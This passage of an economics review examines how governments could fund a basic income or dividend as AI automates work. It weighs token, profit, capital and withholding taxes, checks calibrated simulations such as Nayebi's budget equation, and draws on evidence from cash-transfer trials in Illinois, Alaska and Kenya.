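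Korinek and Lockwood judge taxes on AI and robots by who pays. If a household pays a tax on tokens or on a cleaning robot's services, it is a consumption tax, and governments could collect it through existing sales taxes. If a business pays, the tax enters the price of its products. A drug company that uses AI to design a medicine, and buys chemicals from a supplier that also uses AI, would pay the tax twice, once on its own use and again through the supplier's prices. A rival that did everything by hand would avoid it. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business use. They class taxes on owning robots or compute as taxes on capital, which discourage people from building machines. They would use these mainly in an economy where AI systems reinvest most of what they produce.

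During the transition there may be better reasons to tax AI. One is to correct the layoff trap with a per-task tax. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives another, finding that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider moving to manual ones. Both reasons depend on people having jobs, so neither applies at the post-labour limit.

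A token tax is also a weak way to fund a dividend because its revenue could shrink as a share of output. In Growiec and colleagues' model, software becomes so abundant that nearly all income goes to the hardware it runs on. If θ, the parameter that makes software and hardware complements, is −1 and both have equal weight, software earns half of all income when there is as much cognitive input as physical capital, 9 per cent when there is ten times as much, and 1 per cent when there is a hundred times as much. A 50 per cent tax on software income would then raise 25 per cent of output at first, 4.5 per cent in the second case and 0.5 per cent in the third.

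Growiec and colleagues treat the tax as falling on software alone. But a company that sells access to a model also has to cover its chips and electricity, so a real token tax, charged as a percentage of sales, would fall partly on hardware and fade more slowly. It would still miss robots that run on their owners' computers.

### What Growiec and colleagues expect to last

Growiec and colleagues conclude that two policies keep reducing inequality after AI has taken over all essential work. One is a tax on physical capital, including robots and compute, that funds a basic income rising in line with capital income, and the other is universal basic capital. Both give people part of the income that remains once the shares going to labour and software have fallen to zero. The researchers expect taxes on land, energy and consumption to help as well, but less reliably.

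They also consider a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which governments would cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them and pay out the revenue as a dividend. In their framework, the permits work much like a tax on capital, but are harder to evade because firms pay before they build. A binding cap would limit how much the economy could produce.

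Between the two lasting policies, they lean towards universal basic capital. Each person's payments grow with the capital stock automatically, whereas owners who pay a capital tax have a reason to lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly, and to hide their income or move their machines abroad. The shares would have to be impossible to sell, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues also mention a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, which would make moving abroad less useful. (How far firms shift profits in practice is a matter for evidence.)

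Their ranking concerns inequality, and their framework leaves out the effect of taxes on saving, the point on which Chamley and Judd disagree with Straub and Werning. The best capital tax in the ranking is 100 per cent, which would give everyone the same income as they would get under complete public ownership. But under the tax, private owners would still decide whether to build new machines, and they could earn nothing from them. A public fund that owned everything could keep building machines if voters accepted smaller payments in the meantime.

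## Calibrated simulations: how large a dividend profits could pay for

Several economists have put actual tax rates, wages and profits into their models to estimate how much a government could raise as AI took over work. Most use American data, and most assume that people still do much of the work. The revenue from a profit tax depends first on how large profits would be.

### American profits before and after automation

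Exley's figure of 4.3 trillion dollars a year for American corporate profits is sound, as it is close to the national-accounts measure of profits before tax. It equals about 14 per cent of output, which is roughly 30 trillion dollars. Employees receive about half of output, or 15 trillion. Most of the rest is the income of the self-employed, rent, interest, sales taxes, and the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and machines.

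If firms stopped paying the 46 million well-paid Americans in his example, who together earn 6 trillion dollars, and sales held up, profits would rise to 10.3 trillion. The table shows how this affects the cost of two possible dividends. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, considers paying each adult 12,000 dollars a year, which would cost 11 per cent of output, or about 3.3 trillion dollars. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that paying everyone 15,000 dollars would cost more than 5 trillion.

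| Wages that have become profits | Total profits (trillion dollars) | Part of profits needed for $12,000 per adult | Part of profits needed for $15,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 77% | 116% |
| Those of the 46 million | 10.3 | 32% | 49% |
| All | 19.3 | 17% | 26% |

Replacing the old salaries in full would cost more. The government would have to take 58 per cent of profits in the second row and 78 per cent in the third.

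These sums assume that machines cost nothing to run. Suppose that each dollar of wages saved requires 30 cents a year to replace worn-out chips and other equipment. Only $10.5 trillion of the $15 trillion would then become profit, and the smaller dividend would take 22 per cent of all profits instead of 17. The table also leaves out the taxes the government now collects on wages.

### Replacing the taxes on wages

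Taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of American federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research institute RAND. An earlier RAND report, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), puts the share at 84 per cent, but it counts all individual income tax, which people also pay on dividends and capital gains. Federal revenue is about 5 trillion dollars a year, so if wages disappeared, the government would have to find about 3.3 trillion elsewhere just to keep its present services. Adding the smaller dividend brings the total to 6.6 trillion, or about a third of the profits in the last row of the table.

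At today's rates, taxes on profits would not make up the loss. Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. This gap is not obvious from the statutory rates. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) gives the top federal rates as 37 per cent on wages, 21 per cent on corporate profits and 23.8 per cent on long-term capital gains. A company that earned 100 dollars would pay 21, and a shareholder who received the other 79 as a capital gain could owe about 19 more, for a total of about 40 dollars, slightly more than the 37 owed on 100 dollars of wages taxed at the top rate.

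Few owners pay that much. Many delay selling their shares for years, some leave them to heirs who owe no tax on the earlier gain, and retirement accounts and charities pay little or nothing. Dynan and colleagues allow for this with an effective capital gains rate of 9 per cent, which brings the combined tax on economic rent and on income from existing assets down to 28 per cent. For new investments that earn only the normal return, they estimate a rate of about 10 per cent. Assuming AI's profits are split equally between the two kinds, they arrive at 19 per cent, which they reduce to 15 to allow for evasion. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 per cent on all their income, so every 100 dollars that moves from well-paid staff to owners costs the government about 11 dollars.

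Dynan and colleagues estimate the effect on the federal debt by starting from Congressional Budget Office projections, in which debt rises from 101 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026 to 175 per cent thirty years later. In their most extreme scenario, AI speeds up annual productivity growth by one percentage point, leaving GDP 35 per cent higher. Unemployment rises by 2 points, another 4 per cent of adults leave the labour force, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. Debt ends up 49 points lower than projected. If well-paid workers shared in the gains, it would be 94 points lower, below its present level.

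Little of the improvement is money a government could pay out. In a milder scenario, debt falls by 39 points, of which 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let pensions and public services fall so far behind other incomes. In the extreme scenario, the extra income amounts to 26 per cent of GDP by the thirtieth year. A 15 per cent tax on it would raise about 4 per cent of GDP, and funding the 11 per cent dividend would take a rate of about 42 per cent.

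The sums are smaller still over the next few years. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue in 2030 by up to 216 billion dollars, or about 800 dollars per adult. They expect a smaller gain if the growth goes mainly to capital.

The profits might also not materialise. Price and Suresh sort the possibilities by whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether companies sell AI at a monopoly price or at cost. When a monopolist owns the AI, most of the lost wages become profit. When anyone can use AI at cost, new competitors push prices down, and the dollar value of profits may fall. Lower prices mean a smaller dividend would be enough, but the government would still owe as many dollars as before. If prices fell by a third while output stayed the same, a debt of 101 per cent of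 GDP would rise to 151 per cent.

ITIF (2026), an American technology-policy think tank, argues that concern about the tax base is overstated because most displaced workers will move to new occupations, as they have before. This is a good reason not to rebuild the tax system immediately, and Wenger's own estimate is that AI will displace only 10 to 15 per cent of working hours over the next 15 years. But Price and Suresh calculate that even if displaced workers found similarly paid jobs, the temporary loss of revenue would equal that of a recession. If AI replaced all labour, there would be no new occupations to move to.

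### How productive would AI have to be?

Nayebi, a computer scientist, asks how productive AI would have to be for its profits to pay every adult 12,000 dollars a year if it created no new jobs. He assumes that machines can do 42 per cent of tasks. A parameter γ measures how productive AI is at those tasks compared with existing automation. The government's budget balances when

b = Θ(1 − c)R

Here b, the dividend as a share of output, is 0.11, and R is the share of output that goes to owners of automated capital. A fraction c of their income covers the costs of running AI and complying with regulations. The government captures a fraction Θ of what remains, through taxes or public ownership. Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5 per cent, the effective rate of federal corporate tax, and c at 60 per cent, based on estimates of OpenAI's costs. In his calibration, R is about 14 per cent when γ is 1 and grows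 in proportion to γ^1.5.

AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as existing automation to fund the dividend. If the government captured a third of AI profits instead, 3.2 times would be enough. The first figure ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 under different assumptions about costs. Earlier versions of the paper gave similar multiples and estimated when AI would reach them, from about 2028 if AI capability doubled every year to about 2052 if it doubled every ten years. The latest version drops the dates, compares countries, and presents the result as a test of institutions instead of a forecast.

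The budget equation shows a serious problem with the main result. With Θ at 14.5 per cent and c at 60 per cent, R would have to be 0.11/(0.145 × 0.4), or 190 per cent of output, which is impossible because R cannot exceed 100 per cent. The table applies the same check to the other tax rates Nayebi considers. Its last column gives the dividend the government could pay if owners of AI received all output.

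| Public capture of AI profits | Nayebi's γ | Share of output that owners would have to earn | Largest possible dividend, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (United Arab Emirates) | 7.7 | 306% | 3.6% |
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 | 190% | 5.8% |
| 22% (Norway) | 4.2 | 125% | 8.8% |
| 29.7% (Japan) | 3.5 | 93% | 11.9% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% | 13.2% |

On these assumptions, the United States could not pay the dividend at its present rate of capture, however much AI improved. The most it could pay is about 6,300 dollars per adult. At one-third capture it could pay the dividend, but only if owners of AI earned 83 per cent of all income, which is close to the postlabour limit.

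The productivity multiples mean little. In Nayebi's equation for output, γ multiplies the share of tasks that machines do, and 5.6 times 42 per cent is 235 per cent of all tasks. Raising γ gives machines more of the work without taking any away from people. With the value he uses for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.66, a higher γ lowers the output of a given number of machines and workers. The useful part of the paper is the budget equation, which does not depend on any of this.

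The equation is also very sensitive to running costs. Nayebi subtracts 60 per cent of AI's income before the government takes its share, but much of what an AI company spends on chips and electricity becomes profit for its suppliers, and a tax on all firms would capture some of that profit. If c were zero, a government that captured a third of capital income would need an R of only 33 per cent, which is about the share of American output that capital already earns. That does not make the dividend affordable now, because the government collects far less than a third of capital income and already spends what it collects.

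Nayebi finds that monopoly makes a dividend easier to fund because it creates more profit to tax. He does not recommend monopoly, since customers would pay higher prices and depend on a few suppliers. A government that breaks up AI monopolies should therefore find another source of revenue at the same time, such as public investment. Singapore, for example, taxes corporate profits at only 17 per cent, but its government can also spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on its reserves.

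### A country that taxes profits alone

Nayebi leaves out the possibility that companies move when a country raises its taxes. Benzell and Ye (2024) make this possibility central to *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*. They divide the world into 17 regions, each with a government, households that work, save and retire, and firms that choose between old technology and new technology that uses more capital. In each region, the top 4 per cent of earners are high-skilled, the next 20 per cent middle-skilled and the other 76 per cent low-skilled. In the main scenario, automation speeds up tenfold and capital's share of American income rises from 34 per cent to 60 per cent by 2060.

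American output is then about 75 per cent higher in 2050 than it would otherwise have been. Countries where labour is cheap and capital expensive have less reason to adopt the new technology. China waits until 2046. In the meantime, China and other late adopters grow more slowly because investors move their money to countries like the United States. By 2060, low-skilled Americans earn 10,000 dollars a year more and high-skilled Americans 350,000 dollars more. In a version where AI mainly helps the highly skilled, the low-skilled group's share of national income falls from 22 to 4 per cent.

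Benzell and Ye then add a basic income of 5,000 dollars a year. If the government pays for it with a progressive income tax or a value-added tax (VAT, a tax on consumption), low-skilled people are considerably better off, middle- and high-skilled people are worse off, and output in 2050 is 2 to 3 per cent lower. Low-skilled people do best under the income tax, because they pay part of a VAT themselves.

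A corporate tax has much worse results. Capital-intensive firms in the model can move anywhere, so if one country raises its rate alone, its tax base shrinks and every group is worse off. Benzell and Ye warn that this could be "disastrous", but they do not publish the size of the loss or the rate they tried. Paying 5,000 dollars to each American adult would cost about 1.3 trillion dollars, which would require an extra tax of 31 per cent on today's corporate profits, on top of existing taxes. If a fifth of those profits left the country, the extra rate on the rest would have to be 39 per cent.

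This result has two limits as evidence about a post-labour economy. First, Benzell and Ye explain that the corporate tax base is small compared with labour income, but that would change as wages became profits. Second, they model a country acting alone. They note that international coordination would make a corporate tax more attractive, but they do not simulate it. A tax only on economic rent would also give firms less reason to leave, if the rent came from something immovable, such as land.

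They intended to simulate a capital share of 90 per cent or more but had not done so, because the results no longer fitted governments' planned budgets. At first, countries such as Mexico could not afford their existing welfare payments, because capital left for places that had adopted the new technology. Later, growth was so fast that governments collected more than they planned to spend. A country might therefore have the most trouble paying a dividend during the transition, when its displaced workers would need it most.

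Benzell and Ye also test a version of universal basic capital, which Growiec and colleagues preferred to a tax-funded payment. The government gives most Americans aged 21 to 35 a subsidy of 500 dollars a year and penalises them for spending their savings early. Low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009 gain, but output is 0.5 per cent lower by 2050 and 5 per cent lower by 2100. Higher taxes discourage work, and most of the extra saving flows abroad. This is a poor test of a public fund that receives shares directly from companies, since such a fund would not depend on young people saving out of their wages.

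### When the owners of AI are abroad

Many countries will use AI that foreign companies own. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Leonard Wossnig models such a country, with Britain in mind. He simulates 2,000 households and records every payment as somebody else's receipt, so the model tracks who comes to own the machines. Competition pushes down the return on robots because anyone can build them. The lasting economic rent is the licence fee charged by the foreign owner of the AI models. It equals a quarter of the value that the cognitive half of the economy produces, or about an eighth of total output.

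An ordinary profit tax misses the AI licence fee, because firms can deduct it as a cost. Suppose a British insurer has sales of 100, pays 30 for its AI licence and has 60 in other costs. Its taxable profit is 10, so a 25 per cent profit tax raises 2.5. The owner of the AI pays no tax in Britain on the 30. A 30 per cent withholding tax, which the government collects when the fee leaves the country, would raise another 9. Taxes on robots miss the fee too, and so do taxes on compute, since the servers may be abroad. Wossnig also lists token taxes among those that miss the fee, which is right if only domestic providers pay them. A token tax charged wherever people use AI, like the surcharge that Irwin, Wu and Barez propose, would be closer to the taxes on digital services that Wossnig favours.

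The revenue would be modest unless the rent grew. Wossnig treats a rent of an eighth of output as a cautious assumption, and considers a quarter plausible and a half possible if AI companies gain pricing power and take over whole jobs. The table shows what a withholding tax could raise if the owner did not change its behaviour.

| AI rent as a share of output | Revenue from a 10% withholding tax | Revenue from a 30% withholding tax |
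|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.25% of output | 3.75% of output |
| 25% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 15% |

Tax treaties commonly limit withholding to between a few per cent and the mid-teens, so the middle column is more realistic for now. Of these cases, only a 30 per cent tax on the largest rent would pay for a dividend of 11 per cent of output. The owner could also raise its prices to recover the tax. The main simulations rule this out by holding the rent at a fixed share of output.

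The foreign owner also uses the licence fees to buy shares in domestic companies, until it and other foreigners own about 70 per cent of the country's capital. With a larger rent, they eventually own nearly all of it. A tax on residents' wealth would not reach these holdings, so in a country that imports its AI, the tax base for a dividend may shrink just as wages disappear.

The United States, where the leading AI companies are based, has a different problem because the rent stays in the country but goes to a small number of owners. In Wossnig's simulations, an income tax that pays for a basic income hardly changes who owns wealth. The Gini coefficient for wealth, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, is 0.58 with this policy and 0.63 with no government. A wealth tax reduces it to about 0.15, partly because the model lets the state take shares at their accounting value without lowering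 their price. Growiec and colleagues point out that adding the same sum to everyone's income leaves the absolute gaps between people unchanged, so the reduction in inequality has to come from the tax that funds it.

Some of Wossnig's simulated governments go bankrupt, even when they own companies, because they promise a universal income and spend 10 per cent of output on running costs but tax income at only 15 per cent. Interest compounds until the debt reaches about 420 times annual output per person. A government with a 30 per cent income tax stays solvent.

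The rent is an assumption, which Wossnig bases on evidence that American firms' mark-ups over marginal cost rose from about 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. Economists dispute those figures. If competing models became cheap and interchangeable, licence fees would shrink. Importing countries would then have little foreign rent to tax, but they would also pay less for AI.

All these studies examine what one country could afford. Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that if machines could do all work, a basic income would have to be global. A country with neither AI companies nor other valuable assets could not fund a basic income by taxing profits at home.

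### Losses in an economy where people still work

Benzell and Ye find that a basic income lowers output by 2 to 3 per cent. Dynan and colleagues mention three other models that simulate a basic income across a whole economy and reach a range of conclusions. In economies that depend on workers, a basic income can be expected to reduce output because people with a secure income may work less, and higher taxes on wages give them less reason to work more.

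Both reasons weaken as the labour share falls. Suppose a basic income leads people to work 5 per cent fewer hours, and the machines stay the same. Output falls by about 3 per cent if labour earns 60 per cent of income, 0.5 per cent if it earns 10 per cent, and 0.05 per cent if it earns 1 per cent. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a fall in labour supply may not worry policymakers much if there are permanently too few jobs.

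The loss from lower investment would remain, and could grow, because taxing capital income could permanently slow growth in a fully automated economy. Estimates made while people still work therefore overstate the loss a dividend would cause in such an economy by discouraging work, and may understate the loss from lower investment.

### What the simulations assume about demand

None of these models can show whether a dividend is necessary to sustain demand. Nayebi assumes that the economy always saves and invests 22 per cent of its output. In Wossnig's model, the economy always produces at potential, and investment is whatever output households and the government don't buy. Dynan and colleagues warn that moving income to rich savers could leave demand persistently too low, but they don't model this. In Benzell and Ye's simulations, conditions are the opposite of those for a slump. Interest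 rates rise because firms want to invest heavily while households, expecting to be richer, save less.

We can still put Wossnig's numbers into the national-accounts formula to see how much depends on investment. His households spend 85 per cent of their wages, 35 per cent of their income from capital and 3 per cent of the value of their shares each year. Suppose wages have disappeared, people spend 85 per cent of a dividend, and residents own all the shares. Equipment loses 5 per cent of its value a year.

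At the start of his simulations, capital is worth 2.9 years of output. Owners would spend 35 per cent of output from their income and 9 per cent from their wealth, and firms would spend 14.5 per cent replacing worn-out equipment. If firms did not expand, about 42 per cent of output would go unsold, and closing the gap would take a dividend of about 84 per cent of all income. Later in the simulations, capital is worth about nine years of output. Owners would then spend 35 per cent of output from income and 27 per cent from wealth, and firms would spend 45 per cent on replacement alone. Spending would total 107 per cent of output, so no dividend would be needed to sustain demand.

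The economy reaches the second position only because all saving in the model is spent on machines. If owners stopped buying machines early on, the economy would stay near the first position.

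## Observed behaviour: how people spend payments and how firms respond to profit taxes

The simulations rely on assumptions about how much of a payment people would spend and how much profit would stay where a government could tax it. Economists have measured both, but only in countries where most people live on wages.

### A thousand dollars a month

Between November 2020 and October 2023, a trial in Illinois and Texas randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive 1,000 dollars a month without conditions and a comparison group of 2,000 people to receive 50 dollars a month. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the study. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes below three times the official poverty line. Their household income averaged about 29,900 dollars a year, so the larger payment raised it by around 40 per cent.

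Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that recipients spent at least 310 dollars a month more than the comparison group, over half of it on food, rent and transport. They also earned about 210 dollars less, saved 30 more and took on 60 in new debt. These sums explain about half of the 950-dollar difference between the two groups' monthly payments. Bartik and colleagues suspect that most of the rest was spending people forgot to report, because surveys miss a good deal of it. If all of the rest was unreported spending, recipients spent 81 cents of each dollar. If their net worth instead rose by 5,000 dollars, which the survey could have missed, they spent 65 cents. Another version of the paper's summary gives lower figures, which add up to between 56 and 74 cents.

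These figures understate what people without jobs would spend. Recipients who worked less gave up some wages, so each dollar of payment added only about 78 cents to income. People without jobs have no wages to give up. Recipients spent between 83 and 104 per cent of the income they gained, a range that includes the 90 per cent assumed for recipients in the models of spending.

Everybody also knew that the payments would end after three years, as they did. Standard theory predicts that people save more of a temporary payment than of a permanent one, so a lasting dividend might lead to even more spending. But these recipients were young and poor, and half had less than 1,000 dollars in savings at the start. A thousand people spread over two states are also too few to affect prices or sales, so the trial could not show whether firms would produce more.

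The trial does bear on Scott Santens's argument, from the debate about the layoff trap, that people with a secure income will hold out for better jobs. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied the same participants and found no improvement in the quality of their jobs, despite asking detailed questions about it. Their estimates rule out average wage gains of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients worked one or two hours less a week, mostly to have more leisure, and their partners cut back by about as much. Spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the usual 7.8. For each dollar received, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. These results don't support Santens's argument, but they are weak evidence about displaced workers because few of the participants can have lost their jobs to machines.

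OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job, while employment among people over 30 did not change significantly. Results also differ between trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American pilots since 2017. Across the 30 randomised trials with published results on jobs, employment rose by 0.8 points on average. It fell by 3.2 points in the four largest, which deserve more weight because many of the others were small and lost track of many participants. Whichever result is right, the effect of these employment changes on output would shrink as the labour share fell.

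### When the payment is much larger

The dividend needed to sustain demand could be much larger than the one in the trial. Under the national-accounts formula, it was 43 per cent of output when half of output was invested. In the United States today that would be about 38,000 dollars a year per person, including children, or around 150,000 for a family of four. People receiving that much would probably not behave like the participants in Illinois and Texas.

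*When measuring the effect of large fiscal transfers, there are no shortcuts* (Horwich, 2026) describes a model that the economists Javier Bianchi and Greg Kaplan built and calibrated with survey data on American households. In one example, a poor household spends every extra dollar until it has about 10,000 dollars in wealth, then saves more than half of each further dollar. Scaling up the measured response to a small payment therefore overstates the effect of a large one. Bianchi and Kaplan find that it overstates the effect on output by 34 per cent for a one-off payment worth 2 per cent of GDP, and by half for one worth 5 per cent.

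The required tax depends heavily on how much of the dividend people spend. If recipients of a large dividend spent 70 per cent of it instead of 90, the tax rate would rise from 43 to 60 per cent in the economy that invests half of its output, and no rate would be high enough in the economy that invests a fifth. This may be less of a problem with a regular dividend than with a one-off payment, because households can spend their whole income once they have built up the savings they want. But they would save most in the first years, when firms would also be losing sales because people had just lost their wages.

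Andreolli and Surico (2024), in *'Less is More'*, analysed a survey that asked Italian households what they would do with unexpected gains of different sizes. Households with little cash said they would spend a larger share of a small gain than of a large one, while affluent households said they would spend a larger share of a large gain. The questions were hypothetical, and people do not always do what they expect to do.

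The form of the payment also affects how quickly people spend it. *Five Facts about MPCs* (Boehm, Fize and Jaravel, 2025) reports an experiment on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of extra money that people spend. In May 2022 the researchers gave about a thousand people in France a debit card with 300 euros on it and followed their spending through bank records. With an ordinary card, total spending over the next month rose by 23 per cent of the 300 euros. The rise was 35 per cent when the card lost a tenth of its remaining balance each week, and 61 per cent when any unspent balance expired after three weeks.

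Most participants could have used the card for their usual groceries and left their own money in the bank, losing nothing to the expiry date. Many did not, which is why the expiry date had such a large effect. An expiry date would restrict someone living entirely on a dividend more, because they would have no other money to leave in the bank. A government that wanted the dividend mainly to support sales could use one, but this would prevent recipients from saving for emergencies. Recipients might also get round it by buying things that keep their value.

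### Alaska's yearly dividend

Alaska pays every resident the same yearly dividend from a public fund built up from oil revenue. The payment in 2019 was 1,606 dollars. The dividend is the closest real example of a permanent universal payment from a shared asset, though it is too small to live on.

In *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers*, Küng (2020) used transaction data to show that people spend about 25 per cent of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend on services and non-durable goods within three months. Surprisingly, the share rises with income, and households with high incomes and plenty of money in the bank spend more than half. In *Revisiting the Response of Household Spending to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Kueng, 2015), the same economist traced an earlier finding of no response largely to errors in the incomes that survey participants reported.

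The Alaskan figures measure how soon people spend the payment, not whether they ever do, so they do not necessarily reverse the argument that moving money from rich to poor raises spending. A poor household that uses the payment to pay off debts or get through the winter may have spent all of it by the following autumn. A household earning 300,000 dollars can spend 1,606 dollars at once with little harm, but it might treat 100,000 dollars of extra profit quite differently. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how owners would use the proceeds of automation.

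Two studies reach slightly different results on how cash payments affect employment. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022), which Santens cites for its finding of no effect on total employment, compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. It finds that part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (2022) compares larger and smaller payments, and finds that an extra 1,000 dollars a person shrinks the labour market by 0.8 per cent over a year. Women, especially those with young children, work slightly fewer hours, and men are more likely to have a job in the months after the payment.

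Both studies find signs that the payments create work as well as discouraging it. Jones and Marinescu report that employment responded more favourably in industries that sell locally than in those that export. Restaurants and hairdressers gain when Alaskans have more to spend, while fish exporters don't. In an economy without wages, the same spending would go to automated restaurants, which would run closer to capacity without hiring anyone. The comparison is imperfect because the dividend came from oil money, not from a tax on the restaurants' owners.

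Alaska also provides evidence about how safe such a payment is from political cuts. In 2016 the governor cut the state's payment roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and its size has depended on yearly budget votes ever since. Residents who opposed the cut still had income from work.

### Kenya and the local multiplier

To test whether payments raise output, researchers must give money to enough people in one place to change what local firms sell. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment. The charity GiveDirectly gave about 1,000 dollars each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money and how many neighbouring villages would too. At the peak, the payments were worth more than 15 per cent of the area's yearly output.

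Each dollar given to poor households raised local output by about 2.5 dollars. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent, which suggests that shops, mills and workshops had room to serve more customers. Households that received no cash also spent more. This is strong evidence that giving cash to poor people can raise output where businesses have spare capacity.

Much of the gain for households that received no payment came from wages, however, because busier firms needed more labour. Without wages, the money would pass to the firms' owners after the first purchase. If recipients spend 90 per cent of the money they get and owners 20 per cent, as in the national-accounts section, a dollar from outside would raise output by about 1.1 dollars. The Kenyan money came from donors who lived elsewhere, so nobody in the area had to cut their spending to pay for it. A tax-funded dividend in a closed economy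 would have less effect.

GiveDirectly is also running the longest trial of a basic income, which promises adults in some Kenyan villages about 75 cents a day for twelve years. Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compared these adults after two years with people who had been promised the same amount for only two years. Those with the longer promise had started more businesses. Recipients may therefore invest part of a permanent dividend, although a new shop would find it harder to compete with automated firms than with a neighbouring shop.

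### What the rich buy

The case for a dividend also depends on how much owners would buy without one, and the evidence on this is poor. Newspapers often report that the top tenth of American earners account for nearly half of all consumer spending. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) trace the figure to the research firm Moody's Analytics, and both compare it with official sources that put the share at about half that.

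| Source | Top tenth's share of spending | Top fifth's share, average for the 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | 45.8% (2025) | 57.2% |
| Dallas Fed, using a similar method | – | 56.5% |
| Official household survey | 22.9% (2024) | 38.3% |
| Prototype official series | 25.7% (2023) | – |

Moody's estimates each group's saving from data on its assets and counts the rest of its income as spending, so any error in the saving estimate carries over to the spending estimate. The official survey asks people what they bought, but people forget purchases, and the richest are the least willing to answer. The survey now captures less than 60 per cent of the spending in the national accounts.

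An argument by the economist Antoine Levy helps to narrow the range. The top tenth receive between 30 and 37 per cent of income after taxes and benefits. If they did 45.8 per cent of the spending, they would spend a much larger part of their income than everyone else, whereas nearly all other evidence has them spending a smaller part. They can borrow against their shares or sell some, so 37 per cent is not a strict ceiling, but their true share of the spending seems most likely to be between a quarter and a little over a third. Most people in the top tenth live on salaries that automation could eliminate, so this figure does not measure the spending of owners.

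Economists also disagree about how closely the spending of the rich follows the stock market. Mark Zandi of Moody's warns that a fall in share prices could lead the top fifth, who own almost 90 per cent of shares and mutual funds, to cut back sharply (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve, find a weaker link. In *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, they estimate that the top fifth by income spend 0.8 cents more for each extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else 7.5 cents. On these estimates, if the top fifth lost 10 trillion dollars on the stock market, they would spend only about 80 billion dollars less.

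Beach and colleagues use this gap to explain why American consumers spent about 4.5 per cent less between 2012 and 2019 than earlier experience would have predicted from their incomes and wealth. Much of the new wealth had gone to the top fifth, and this accounts for nearly 90 per cent of the shortfall. The shortfall is a small, real example of the problem a dividend is meant to solve. The economy eventually returned to full employment, though with very low interest rates and large government deficits.

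How much owners spend also depends on the form in which they receive their profits. Sweden taxed wealth until 2007, so its government recorded every household's shares. Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi (2020), in *Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, used these records to compare how much people spent from dividends and from rising share prices. The richest 30 per cent spent about 3 per cent of the gain when their shares rose in value. Households at every level of wealth spent between 40 and 60 per cent of their dividends.

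The two rates give very different results in the national-accounts formula. Suppose that firms invest half of output and recipients spend 90 per cent of their basic income. If owners spend 3 per cent of their profits, because companies keep the money and share prices rise, the government needs a tax of 54 per cent to sustain demand. If companies pay out their profits and owners spend half, no basic income is needed to sustain demand. Rules that pushed companies to pay out idle cash could therefore provide some of the demand that a basic income would, but they would give nothing to people who own no shares. The Swedish study measured responses to ordinary yearly changes in payouts, and people probably would not still spend half if their dividends grew many times over. For large, lasting gains, the estimates of lifetime saving cited earlier, in which rich Americans spend 35 to 49 cents of each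 dollar, are a better guide.

Comparing the average spending rates of rich and poor households can still exaggerate the effect of redistribution. *Estimating the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, published by the Boston Fed, examines a transfer of income from the wealthiest 1 per cent of households to the other 99. Average spending rates imply that consumption would rise by 440 billion dollars a year, but the gain is 230 billion when calculated from how people's spending changed with their income over two years. Many of those income changes are temporary, and spending responds less to temporary changes, so the lower figure may understate the effect of a permanent dividend.

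### Profits that move

A company with subsidiaries in several countries can partly choose where to report its profit. It can place a patent with a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it. Those payments count as costs for the subsidiaries in high-tax countries, so they move taxable profit to the low-tax country.

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of the profits they earned outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. Wier and Zucman later put the share at 37 per cent for 2019, or close to a trillion dollars, and the lost tax at about a tenth of the world's corporate tax revenue. Foreign-owned firms in havens report several times as much profit per dollar of wages as local firms do, and the economists treat the excess as shifted. Other researchers, including Jennifer Blouin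 and Leslie Robinson, argue that some of the data double-count profits and that the true loss is much smaller.

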